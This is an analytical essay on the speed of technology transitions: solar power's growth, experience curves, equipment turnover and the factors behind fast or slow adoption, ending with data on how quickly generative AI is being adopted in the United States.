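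The 17 years measure solar's pace so far and are not a forecast. Smil counts a transition as starting when a source reaches 5%, so by his rule solar's has not begun. On the substitution method, solar will pass 5% in 2027 if output grows by about 600 TWh in both 2026 and 2027, as the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects according to Solarserver's *IEA* (2026). On the current method, it will reach 5% around 2030 if output keeps doubling every three years, and around 2037 if output only repeats 2025's increase each year.

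Smil was wrong about solar's pace, but his broader prediction of a slow global move away from fossil fuels has held up better. He put their share of world energy at 87% in 2012, and the Energy Institute puts it at 86% in 2025. Comparing these figures understates the decline, because Smil's almost certainly comes from a different method, the substitution method. *Lessons from previous energy transitions* (Wayth, 2024) uses that method and gives "over 80%" for 2023. Even so, a fall of five or six points in more than a decade is slow.

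### Why costs fell

The cost of many manufactured goods falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Economists call this an experience curve, or Wright's law, and write it as

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which the cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

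With an assumed learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. A panel that costs $1.00 at the start costs $0.80 after cumulative output doubles once, $0.64 after two doublings and $0.51 after three. Once output has grown a hundredfold, it costs $0.23.

The time this takes depends on how quickly cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) projected solar costs on the assumption that cumulative production would keep growing by 32% a year, which doubles it every two and a half years. At a 20% learning rate, the cost then halves in under eight years. If cumulative production grew by only 4% a year, halving the cost at the same learning rate would take about 55 years. Fast growth lowers costs, and lower costs attract more buyers, which can extend an early lead.

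Panels suit this process because factories make them in huge numbers to a few standard designs. Wayth contrasts them with oil and gas, where every reservoir is different and engineers can reuse less of what they learned on the last one. Larger factories, as well as experience, lowered costs. They account for more than a third of the fall in module costs between 2001 and 2012, according to research cited in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020).

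Recent prices may also exaggerate the progress, because they can fall below the cost of production. Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026), a news report on the IEA's latest renewables forecast, says that more than 90% of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money and that over 70 companies have declared bankruptcy since 2024.

The same doubt applies to batteries. Ember reports that their costs fell by 20% in 2024 and another 45% in 2025, for a combined fall of 56%. The world's battery storage capacity grew by 66% in 2025, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). If cumulative output grew at the same rate, a 20% learning rate would explain a fall of only about 15% that year. Most of the 2025 fall must have had another cause, perhaps cheaper materials or a price war like the one in solar.

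### Small units and large ones

Wilson and colleagues tested whether technologies that come in small, cheap units spread and improve faster than those in large, expensive ones. They compared energy technologies ranging from household devices to power stations, using a different set for each characteristic they tested.

| Characteristic | With smaller or cheaper units | Variation explained by unit size or cost |
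|---|---|---|
| Time from 1% to 50% of the market | shorter | 22% |
| Cost reduction per doubling of output | larger | 33% |
| Technical lifetime | shorter | 80% |
| Number of component parts | smaller | 77% |

The relationship between unit cost and speed is statistically significant but weak. Its fit and p-value imply a sample of about 35 technologies, and unit cost explains just over a fifth of the variation in speed among them. Profitability also affects speed, and the comparison does not control for it. The result for learning is more robust because it holds after Wilson and colleagues remove the savings from building larger units.

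They also examined cost overruns in 350 electricity projects. The risk of an overrun tended to rise with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and fuel-burning plants, but to fall with size for solar and wind. A larger dam or reactor is harder to build, whereas a larger solar farm mostly needs more of the same panels, so its builders repeat a familiar job.

Small units make fast growth more likely, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Cars are fairly small, yet they were the slowest technology in the comparison, because they changed roads and the way people organised their lives. Nuclear plants are large, and nuclear power became more expensive with experience, but it still spread where governments backed it strongly, as in France.

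Pakistan is perhaps the clearest example of how quickly solar can be installed. Solar's share of the country's electricity rose from 3% to 22% in four years, Ember reports, and the government cancelled cargoes of liquefied natural gas planned for 2026 and 2027. The implied turnover time is eight years, slightly less than for French nuclear power. In many countries, households and small firms facing expensive fuel and unreliable supply are buying their own rooftop panels, according to WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026). They can install these without waiting for a national plan or a new power line.

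### The record of solar forecasts

Official projections have mostly been too low. *How predictable is technological progress?* notes that in the mid-2010s the IEA's high-renewables scenario had solar supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, a figure that had recently been raised from 11%. The IEA's current expectations for solar output and electricity demand imply that solar will pass 11% in 2027, 23 years earlier than the IEA first projected. *Beyond 2050* (2025), a study of how solar and wind equipment will need replacing, also finds that earlier IEA scenarios consistently underestimated solar's growth.

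Many forecasters expected solar's growth to slow because panels produce no power at night and storage was expensive. This problem mattered less while solar's share was small and other power plants could cover the gaps. Storage then became much cheaper. Smil had allowed for that possibility, although in 2014 the only good large-scale method he knew of was pumping water uphill.

Outdated costs were another source of error. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares its cost forecasts with scenarios from the models of the economy, energy and climate that the UN's climate panel collects. For solar, 85% of the scenarios have costs above the study's median forecast, and some project less renewable capacity in 2040 than already exists. For wind, the scenarios and forecasts agree well. A modeller who starts with solar costs that are too high will project too few panels and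 therefore too little cost reduction from learning, which makes the original error larger.

Some of these projections were never meant as predictions. In one scenario in its 2025 outlook, the IEA projected that solar additions would average 540 gigawatts (GW) a year to 2035, about the level of 2024 (pv magazine, *IEA warns global solar growth may plateau at 540 GW annually*, 2025). That scenario includes only policies already in place, and the IEA blamed the plateau largely on the difficulty of fitting more solar into power systems. The IEA counted 605 GW of additions in 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026). The trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW.

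The plateau looked much less pessimistic a year later. China replaced fixed prices for solar power with compulsory auctions, and its new solar installations fell by 55% in the first nine months of 2026. Infobae reports that the IEA expects the world to add 733 GW of renewables of all kinds in 2026, 11% less than in 2025. If solar makes up three-quarters of that, roughly its share in 2025, it will add about 550 GW. RTÉ reported that in October 2025 the IEA had already lowered its forecast for growth in renewable capacity by 2030, from 5,500 GW to 4,600 GW, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China.

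Optimists made large errors too. In 1976 Amory Lovins, an advocate of renewable energy, claimed that small, decentralised renewable sources would provide a third of America's energy by 2000. *How predictable is technological progress?* extrapolated solar's 30-year growth rate of 42.5% a year, which would take it to 20% of world energy in 2027. The paper presented this as an illustration and warned that solar would need new supporting technologies once it became a major source. On that trend, solar would have passed 10% in 2025, when its actual share was about 4%. Solar output has grown by about 27% a year since 2015, faster than the official scenarios projected but far slower than the old trend.

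### What still changes slowly

Solar panels produce most at midday, and grids need new lines and storage to use their output. The consultancy Kearney writes in the Energy Institute's review that grids, storage and other ways of balancing supply and demand are not growing as fast as generation. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) lists grid connection delays among the obstacles to new renewable plants. Grid operators increasingly tell solar plants to cut their output, and a market survey by de l'Epine (2026) identifies these cuts as a growing threat to profits. Solarserver reports that wholesale electricity prices are falling below zero more often because power systems cannot adjust quickly enough.

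Batteries help, but they are starting from a small base. The world installed about 250 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025. If charged and discharged once a day, they would shift about 91 terawatt-hours a year, which is 14% of the solar output added in 2025 but only 3% of all solar output. Chile and Australia are well ahead of this average, having installed enough storage to shift more than half of their new solar output.

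Heavy industry is even harder to power with solar energy. Wilson and colleagues know of no technology built in small units that could replace current ways of making steel or cement, or of flying long distances. Solar panels can serve these uses only if engineers find ways to run them on electricity or on fuels made with it. Even if panels generated all of today's electricity, they would meet less than a quarter of the demand for energy.

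Existing power stations last for decades, so new supply has mostly been meeting new demand, as it did on the Soviet railways in the 1950s. In 2025 electricity demand rose by 849 TWh and solar output by 636 TWh. The growth in solar and other low-carbon sources was just enough to reduce fossil-fuelled generation by 0.2%. Across the whole energy system, coal, oil and gas all reached record highs. Power companies can also start using old plants more heavily again. When American gas prices rose by half in 2025, they burned more coal, and the country's coal consumption grew by 10%.

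Electric cars show the same lag between sales and stock. Ember reports that they made up more than a quarter of new cars sold worldwide in 2025. If we assume that a car lasts 15 years and the number of cars is steady, new cars replace about 7% of the fleet each year, so electric cars at a quarter of sales replace less than 2%. Even so, China's consumption of petrol and diesel has been falling for two years, probably in part because of electric vehicles.

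### Capital intensity and unit size

A solar panel needs no fuel, so its owner pays nearly the whole cost before it generates anything and recovers the money over decades. Smil's argument about enormous investment should therefore apply fully to solar power, but solar has grown much faster than coal, oil or gas did.

His argument depends on both the total cost and the size of each commitment. France had to commit to its reactors years in advance, whereas buyers of solar panels can start with a few, see how they perform and order more. Lenders risk less on each project, and a mistake in one need not delay the next. Manufacturers also get thousands of chances to improve a product in the time it takes to build one reactor.

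But solar, like the diesel locomotive, entered a system that others had already built. Its early growth relied on existing power lines and on fossil-fuelled plants that could run after dark. As its share grows, it depends more on new transmission lines, which are long and expensive and often meet local opposition. The fast growth of panels is good evidence against the claim that transitions are slow wherever equipment is costly and long-lived, but it is weaker evidence about systems whose equipment comes in large, indivisible pieces or requires users to rebuild the surrounding networks.

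## What made some transitions faster than others

Reactors and solar panels are expensive and last for decades, yet both have spread quickly in some countries. Cost and long life therefore can't fully explain why other transitions were slow. The table lists the main cases from slowest to fastest. "Long" means equipment typically lasts 20 years or more, and the lifetimes are broad categories rather than measurements.

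| Change | Turnover time (years) | Equipment life | New infrastructure needed | Who decided | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, wood to coal | 280 | Long | Chimneys, canals | Households and firms | Cheaper heat, more smoke |
| World, rise of oil | 95 | Mixed | Wells, refineries, pipelines, roads | Many separate buyers | Different in each use |
| World shipping, coal to oil | 35 | Long | Tankers, fuel stores in ports | Shipowners | Lighter fuel, more cargo |
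| US factories, steam to motors | 31 | Long | Power stations, new buildings | Factory owners | Small until owners rebuilt |
| US homes, electric light | 25 | Short for lamps, long for wiring | Power stations, wires | Households | Cleaner, safer light at once |
| World, solar panels | 17 | Long | Little at first | Households, firms, utilities | Electricity without fuel |
| US railways, steam to diesel | 12 | Long | Little | Private companies | Lower running costs at once |
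| US roads, horses to cars | 12 | Short | Little at first, then surfaced roads | Households and firms | Faster travel at once |
| France, nuclear power | 10 | Long | Reactor and fuel industries | State company | Same electricity as before |
| Netherlands, natural gas | 9 | Mixed | Gas field, pipelines | Government | Convenience |
| Pakistan, solar panels | 8 | Long | Little at first | Mostly households and firms | Less need for costly fuel |
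| Indonesia, gas stoves | 3–4 | Short | Gas terminals and depots | Government, then households | Free stove, subsidised gas |

Long-lived equipment was involved in both fast and slow transitions in the table, so equipment life alone does not determine speed. Governments or state companies led three of the four fastest changes, but the Soviet railway ministry replaced steam locomotives no faster than American companies did. Grubler and colleagues cite Everett Rogers's point that people may resist an official choice they think is worse than what they have, so official backing can fail to speed up a change.

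The cases differ more clearly in how much users had to change before they benefited. English villagers needed a canal and a suitable hearth before coal was worth burning, and American factory owners needed a new building to get the most from motors. A household needed only a wire and a lamp. France and the Netherlands had to build large supply systems, but in each country a central body could plan the work, and users had to change little. Shipping fits this pattern poorly, because the change took about 35 years even though owners could convert a ship cheaply and save fuel immediately.

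A dozen cases are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. The fast national transitions were centrally directed, but they also used technology that others had already developed, and several took place in small markets. Studies that apply one measure to a larger set of technologies can test each cause better.

### Complexity and market size

Grubler and colleagues rank changes in American and Soviet transport by how many things had to change together. The years are turnover times.

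| Kind of change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| New machine on an existing network (steam locomotives replaced) | 12 | 13 |
| Upgrade of a network (US: sleepers treated against decay; USSR: electrified track) | 26 | 27 |
| Construction of a network (length of railway) | 54 | 37, then 44 in a second expansion |
| All transport networks together | 80 | 80 |

They conclude that complexity slows change, because the times rise at each step in two countries with opposite political systems. For railway construction, however, the political contrast is partly mistaken, because the 37-year expansion had its midpoint in 1890, under the Russian Empire and before the Soviet Union existed. The second-level comparison also pairs different projects, since treating wooden sleepers is much simpler than hanging electric wires over a railway.

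The 80-year figure for all transport networks is long partly because canals, railways, surfaced roads and air routes grew one after another. Their combined length would have taken longer to grow than any one of them, even if each had been easy to build. But the history of American roads also suggests that networks change more slowly than the machines that use them. Cars replaced horses in 12 years, while surfacing the roads took about 75. A new machine can spread quickly when it works with what people already have, and the surrounding network changes later if it has to.

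Complexity can also slow the countries that led the previous transition. When machines, buildings and skills fit together, replacing one part may bring little benefit until the owner replaces the others too. The economist Marvin Frankel described this effect in 1955, using textile manufacturing as his example. American mills adopted new machinery quickly, while England's industry was committed to the previous generation of machines and fell behind.

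Technologies with larger markets take longer to spread. In *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, Wilson (2012) compared nine technologies, from oil refineries and nuclear plants to cars and light bulbs. He measured the total capacity each eventually reached, adjusted for the size of the energy system, and how long it took to grow from 10% to 90% of that capacity. Technologies that grew larger took longer, even though the nine differed greatly in cost and in the infrastructure they needed.

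In Wilson's fitted curve, a tenfold increase in a technology's final size goes with about 21 more years of growth in its first market. The relationship explains 63% of the variation, which is a lot for nine such different technologies. The sample may leave out some of the fastest recent growth, because Wilson included only technologies that had reached at least 60% of their estimated ceiling. He dropped solar panels and mobile phones because their growth was at too early a stage.

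Grubler and colleagues suggest that larger markets take longer to change because they include more people who resist change and need more supporting infrastructure and wider-reaching rules. Complexity and market size may therefore be partly the same cause, because a technology that spreads across an economy has more kinds of users, and each kind may need different complementary changes.

### The formative phase

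Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measure the formative phase from when makers first sell a product in a continuing series, rather than as a one-off, until 2.5% of potential users have adopted it. The phase lasted an average of 22 years across 16 very different technologies.

The individual figures range from 4 years for fluid catalytic cracking, an oil-refining process, to 85 for stationary steam engines. Jet aircraft took 7 years, nuclear power 13, mobile phones 14 and cars 23. Without the steam engine, the average falls to about 18 years.

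The choice of start and end dates affects the average length of the formative phase more than any single technology does. With the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end, the average rises from 22 years to 75. Wind power took 15 years counting from 1977, when Danish manufacturers began regular production, but 115 years on the longest count, which starts with experiments in the 1880s. Coal-fired power stations took 9 years by Bento and Wilson's preferred definition. Wilson's earlier study gave 50 years, because he ended the phase when new units reached a tenth of the largest size eventually built.

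Bento and Wilson also tested what makes the phase longer or shorter. A "ready substitute" is a technology that can use existing infrastructure and serve an existing demand.

| Characteristic | Average formative phase (years) |
|---|---|
| Ready substitutes | 17 |
| Technologies that are not ready substitutes | 31 |
| Equipment that lasts 20 years or more | 22 |
| Equipment that lasts less than 20 years | 22 |
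| Units larger than 1 megawatt | 22 |
| Units smaller than 1 megawatt | 24 |
| High initial cost | 42 |
| Low initial cost | 25 |

Of these four comparisons, only the one for ready substitutes passed Bento and Wilson's statistical test, which was lenient. They assigned technologies to the categories by judgement, and most of the difference comes from the steam engine, one of the six technologies that were not ready substitutes. Without it, the average for that group falls from 31 years to about 20, close to the 17 for ready substitutes. The cost comparison covers only seven technologies, so it could easily miss a real effect.

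Some expensive technologies passed through the formative phase very quickly. The Second World War sped up catalytic cracking, jet aircraft and nuclear power because military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their inventions. Large, costly equipment therefore does not always need a long formative phase, although the conditions that shortened it in these cases were extreme.

Increasing the size of a technology's units too soon can cause trouble later. Wilson counts more than 775 coal-fired units built over five decades before their size rose sharply, but only 25 nuclear units built over about ten years before theirs did. The largest reactors became five times bigger in the decade after the first commercial one opened in 1956. Wilson considers this early scale-up one reason that nuclear plants became too complex and costly to keep spreading.

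Danish manufacturers installed more than 1,400 wind turbines, most of them small, before making them much larger. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands pushed for large turbines early, and the effort did not create a lasting industry. The lessons engineers learned from repeated trials seem to have mattered more than the number of years that passed.

Bento and Wilson expected products that makers can build and test cheaply to get through the formative phase faster, but they did not find this. Washing machines took 15 years and electric bicycles took 35, even though neither is a large machine. Makers may have needed less time to perfect these products than to find a design people wanted and a price they would pay.

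### How equipment life limits replacement

Once buyers prefer a new machine, the life of the old ones limits how fast it can replace them. Suppose that a machine lasts L years, that the ages of the machines in use are evenly spread, and that owners always replace an old machine with the new kind. A fraction 1/L of the stock then wears out each year. After t years, the share of the new kind is

share = t / L

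If equipment lasts L years, the new technology's share reaches 10% after 0.1L years and 90% after 0.9L years, so the turnover time between those two points is 0.8L years. That is 32 years for a power station that lasts 40 years, and 4 years for a machine that lasts 5.

Catalytic converters in American cars nearly fit these assumptions, because buyers of new cars had no choice. For cars that last ten years, the formula gives a turnover time of eight years, while Grubler and colleagues report ten. Some cars last much longer than average, so the last part of a replacement takes longer than the formula predicts.

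If machines had the same chance of failing each year whatever their age, the last stretch would be much longer, and the turnover time would be L × ln 9, or about 2.2L, where L is the average life. For a power station with an average life of 40 years, it would rise from 32 years to 88. Cars wear out with age, so they are much closer to the simple case of 0.8L.

Growing demand speeds up the change because owners buy machines to expand as well as to replace. If the total stock grows by a fraction g each year, the new kind's share becomes

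share = 1 − (1 − t/L) / (1 + g)^t

Owners can also scrap old machines before they wear out. The table applies both possibilities to equipment that lasts 40 years.

| Conditions | Years to reach 50% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant stock, normal retirement | 20 | 32 |
| Stock grows by 3% a year | 12 | 28 |
| Stock grows by 7% a year | 7 | 21 |
| Constant stock, owners scrap old machines twice as fast | 10 | 16 |

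Growth speeds up the early part of the change most. At 7% a year, the new kind reaches half the stock in about a third of the usual time, but the turnover time falls by only a third. Many old machines are still working at that point, although they are a small part of a larger total. Scrapping machines early shortens every stage, but owners have to give up equipment that still works.

Both effects help explain the fast cases with long-lived equipment. American railways replaced steam locomotives in 12 years, half the time the formula gives for an assumed locomotive life of 30 years. They scrapped many steam locomotives early and needed fewer diesels because diesels were more powerful. France's nuclear share rose quickly partly because the country was using more electricity. The share was also based on output rather than the number of stations, so an idle oil-fired station stopped counting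 even if it was still standing.

The formula gives an upper limit on the speed of a transition, because it assumes that buyers choose the new kind from the first day. A machine that lasts five years could still take thirty to spread if most buyers saw no reason to want it. The relevant lifespan may also be that of something other than the machine. A factory owner could replace a motor fairly often, but the full benefit depended on a building that might stand for half a century. A similar question arises for AI, because chips have much shorter lives than the buildings and power stations that serve them.

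### Investment and profit

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how quickly firms in four industries adopted twelve innovations. He assumed that the proportion of remaining firms that adopt in a given period depends on how many have adopted already, how profitable the innovation is and how much it costs to install. If m is the share of firms that have adopted, a simplified version of his model is

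dm/dt = r · m · (1 − m)

In Mansfield's model, adoption follows a logistic curve with steepness r, and it starts slowly because there are few users to imitate. Mansfield estimated r for each innovation and then tried to explain the differences.

Profitability and capital cost accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in how quickly firms adopted innovations, according to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*. Adding the durability of the old equipment, the growth of the firms and the state of the business cycle did not improve the explanation. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation.

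Mansfield's result for durability can be reconciled with the replacement formula because he counted a firm as an adopter when it began to use an innovation, even if most of its old equipment was still running. A railway can buy its first diesel locomotive long before it retires its last steam engine. In a later study of 30 American railways, Mansfield found that more than 70% took over eight years to switch fully to diesel, and 10% took more than 14 years. Equipment life may have little effect on when firms start to switch but a large effect on when they finish.

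In 1979 Stephen Davies published a similar study of 22 industrial innovations. Grubler and colleagues report that investment and expected profitability explained the differences in speed very well in both sets, once the models accounted for differences between industries. The turnover times ranged from 2 years for the tin can in American brewing to 52 for an electric hygrometer, which measures humidity, in British textile weaving. A hygrometer costs little compared with a factory's machinery, so the slowest innovation was probably not the one that required the most capital.

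In Mansfield's sample, an innovation that cost twice as much to install spread just as fast if it was 2.3 times as profitable, so a percentage change in installation cost mattered slightly more than the same percentage change in profitability. This helps explain why Indonesia's free stoves spread so quickly, and why expensive equipment can still spread fast if it is profitable enough.

The close fit to Mansfield's data deserves some caution. His model used a separate constant for each of the four industries and also estimated the effects of profit and investment. Fitting six numbers to only twelve observations makes a close fit much easier to achieve. Davies's larger data set is useful support because it came from a different country and mostly from different industries.

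Cost and profitability also change as a technology spreads. Metcalfe notes that makers improve a product as they sell more of it, and that their production capacity affects its price and how fast customers can get it. The makers of the old technology often improve their products too. Falling prices increased sales of solar panels, and those sales lowered prices further. A model that treats cost as fixed can describe differences between innovations without showing how much cost affected the speed of their adoption.

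Falling costs probably also explain why electric light spread much faster than earlier kinds of lighting. Fouquet found that earlier British transitions, to gas light and whale-oil lamps, took 75 to 126 years. He attributes fast transitions to a service that people value, quickly falling costs and strong growth in demand. Electric light met all three conditions, even though its power stations required heavy investment.

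### Does heavy investment make a technology slow?

Gross, Hanna and colleagues tested the role of capital intensity more directly in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* They compared four ways of generating electricity with nine end-use and consumer products, such as cars, televisions, mobile phones and light bulbs. They measured the time from the first laboratory test or prototype until the number of products in use, or the installed capacity of a type of power station, reached 20% of its highest recorded level.

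| Median number of years | Power generation | End-use and consumer products |
|---|---|---|
| From invention to first commercial sale or operation | 24 | 12 |
| From then to widespread use | 19 | 15 |
| Total | 43 | 27 |

Power generation took 16 years longer, as Smil's argument about investment would predict. Gross and colleagues suggest that power stations are slow to replace because they last for several decades, and that engineers need time to build larger units. But about 12 of the 16 years came before the new technology was on the market, so the long life of existing power stations can't explain those 12 years. Expensive prototypes, difficult science or weak demand might explain them.

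After market entry, the difference was only four years and is based on four power technologies. One of these, the efficient gas-fired station, reached widespread use in Britain within five years of arriving there in 1990. European rules had restricted gas for power since 1975, and Britain had just opened its electricity market to competition. Manufacturers had sold large stations of this kind in Japan and France since 1970. Like France's reactors, Britain's gas-fired stations spread quickly because the technology already worked and the country was ready to build it.

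The definition of widespread use strongly affects the results. Cars were the slowest of the 13 technologies, at 69 years. By Gross and colleagues' definition, they reached widespread use in the United States in 1954, when the number of household vehicles reached a fifth of its 2014 level of 258 million. Cars had replaced horses long before then. Their turnover time as a share of road vehicles was 12 years, but they took 46 years from the Model T to meet Gross and colleagues' definition. Population and income growth account for much of the difference.

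Technologies that are still growing have the opposite problem. Their time to widespread use is measured to 20% of their highest level so far, which is below their final peak, so it comes out too short. LED bulbs are listed at 24 years, but in 2016 they made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes, and Gross and colleagues accept that they had not yet reached widespread use. The comparison also leaves out products that failed.

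Consumer products that replaced existing ones took a median of 27 years, while those that created a new market took 35.5. Gross and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, since cash machines and video recorders both created new markets yet took less than 30 years. Still, their results fit Grubler's ranking, in which technologies tend to spread sooner when the infrastructure and habits they need already exist. The need for heavy investment probably slows change, but this evidence suggests that it adds years rather than generations once a technology is ready to sell.

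### Have the delays become shorter?

Countries that adopt a technology later usually adopt it faster. In Wilson's data, a tenfold increase in final size went with about 21 more years of growth in first markets, about 14 in the former Soviet Union and its neighbours, and 7 in other later markets. The last figure is based on only four technologies. Latecomers still need to develop local skills, and Wilson found no sign that they could increase the size of their power plants faster than the pioneers had.

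Countries that adopted a technology faster have often ended up using less of it. Americans bought cars throughout the twentieth century, while most of Japan's growth in car ownership came in a few decades after 1950. By the 1990s Japan had only slightly more cars per person than the United States had in the 1930s. Finland and Sweden, which were early users of mobile phones, had 1.2 to 1.3 phones per person in the late 2000s, compared with about 0.85 in the United States and Japan. A country can thus complete its S-curve quickly because its use levels off at a lower point.

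It is much less certain that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Bento and Wilson found that formative phases have not clearly become shorter over time, even though the early steam engine's was very long. They cite studies of household products that also found no acceleration. However, Golder and Tellis (1997) found that products introduced after the Second World War took less time to reach rapid sales growth, and Meade and Islam (2006) review other evidence of faster diffusion.

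Gross and colleagues see signs that recent products developed more quickly, but their measure makes products that have not yet peaked look faster. The apparent speed-up may also reflect the mix of products. Flat-screen televisions took 20 years to go from invention to widespread use, compared with 44 for cathode-ray sets. But when flat screens arrived, broadcasters already had stations and programmes, and most buyers already had a place in the living room for a television.

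## How fast AI is being adopted

ChatGPT, the first mass-market product built on generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request), appeared in November 2022. By the spring of 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. AI's capability has grown much faster than its adoption, while its effect on how firms organise production is still small and hard to measure.

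### Capability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time. It measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the length doubled about every five months. By May 2026, METR had measured a model at 16 hours or more, but it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring lengths above 16 hours.

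These figures measure how models perform on tests, which doesn't depend on how many people use them. Task length also has no final share, so it has no turnover time. It is more like a steam engine's fuel economy, which doesn't show how many mills had bought the engine.

Rapid improvement in AI also makes adoption figures hard to compare over time. A firm that used a chatbot to draft letters in 2023 counts as a user, and so does a firm in 2026 whose AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) write much of its software.

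### ChatGPT's users

ChatGPT had under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 and nearly 800 million by August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. *Three Years to Everywhere*, by scenarica, cites the 900 million that OpenAI reported in February 2026. The number doubled in seven months and then grew by only about an eighth in the next six. Part of the slowdown may be due to people moving to rival products, whose users these figures leave out.

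Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that 10% of the US population used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30% about six months later. That implies a turnover time of under two years, shorter than for Indonesia's free gas stoves. But the starting figure looks too low, because a YouGov poll had already found 18% of American adults using ChatGPT weekly in April 2024. Starting from that poll gives a turnover time of about seven years, though the two sources don't count quite the same people.

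### American firms

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and accounts. It began calling the technology "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 because of an executive order.

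In late 2025, about 10% of firms answered yes to the old survey question about AI use and about 18% to the broader new one, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). A chart that joined the two series would show a sudden jump caused only by the new wording, so turnover time has to be calculated separately for each.

Under the old question, the share rose from 3.7% in late 2023 to about 10% two years later, so the odds almost tripled, from 0.038 to 0.111. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) dates the 3.7% to December 2023. The implied turnover time is about eight years with that date, or about nine if the figure is for September.

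*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Census series by the consultant Kent Applied, gives the results for the broader question from every survey since November 2025. The turnover times below assume that every firm eventually adopts AI.

| Period | Share of firms using AI | Implied turnover time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to July 2026, rounded figures | 18% to 22% | 12 years |
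| November 2025 to May 2026 | 17.3% to 19.5% | 14 years |
| May to October 2026 | 19.5% to 24.6% | 6 years |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 9 years |
| First six surveys to last six before the October rewording | 17.9% to 23.3% | 9 years |

Shifting the dates by a few months can double the estimate. Comparing six-survey averages is the most reliable method, because the Bureau divides its 1.2 million businesses into groups that each answer once every twelve weeks, so six successive surveys cover the whole sample once. The first two results with the "Super Intelligence" wording, 24.2% and 25.0%, show no obvious break from earlier results.

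The other large uncertainty is how many firms will ever use AI. If only a fraction K of firms ever do, the quantity that grows exponentially is s / (K − s) instead of s / (1 − s). The next table applies this to the six-survey averages.

| Share of firms that eventually adopt | Implied turnover time | When 90% of those firms would use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1 years | 2033 |
| 75% | 8.3 years | 2032 |
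| 50% | 6.7 years | 2030 |
| 30% | 3.5 years | 2027 |

As with coal, assuming a lower ceiling makes the transition look faster. The data give some reason to doubt the lowest ceiling, 30%, because growth should then have started to slow once the share passed 15%, but it sped up in the summer of 2026. The data can't distinguish between the other three ceilings, since even with a ceiling of 50%, growth would be fastest at about today's share.

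A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reported by TechInformed, checks firms' plans to use AI against what they were doing half a year afterwards. Plans from the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share of users would rise by more than 25% in that time, but it rose by only 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were. Businesses no longer seem to overestimate their future use, but six-month plans can't show where the share will level off.

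The Census count gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper that uses a special supplement to the survey, finds that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. By October 2026, AI use had reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 21.1% among those with five to nine. Large firms have more kinds of work in which someone might try AI, so their rate of use would probably be higher even if each department were no more likely to adopt it than a small business.

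Some other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) includes data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, showing that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners, 86% of whom used AI. But Ramp's customers may not be typical, and the surveyed owners had all attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, so the Census sample is a better guide to the whole economy.

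### Computers and the internet at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming designed their survey for comparison with earlier technologies. In 1984 the US government began asking workers, "Do you use a computer for your job?" The three economists ask the same question about generative AI, in a survey of about 5,000 people each quarter. They count years from the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT. (They chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT.)

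The table combines their figures with those in the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). The latest AI figures come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The table covers use at work or at home.

| Share of Americans using it | Personal computer | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 years | 2 years | under 2 years |
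| 40% | about 12 years | about 5 years | under 2 years |
| 60% | 12 to 20 years | 7 years | about 3.5 years |

The gap is narrower at work. Three years after the IBM PC came out, 25% of workers used a computer for their job, while 41% used generative AI three years after ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues' first results, from 2024, showed AI spreading at work only about as fast as the PC had. In those results, AI's lead came from use outside work, where 34% of people used AI and only 5% had used a PC. The 2026 version of their paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, has higher AI figures and concludes that AI spread faster at work too.

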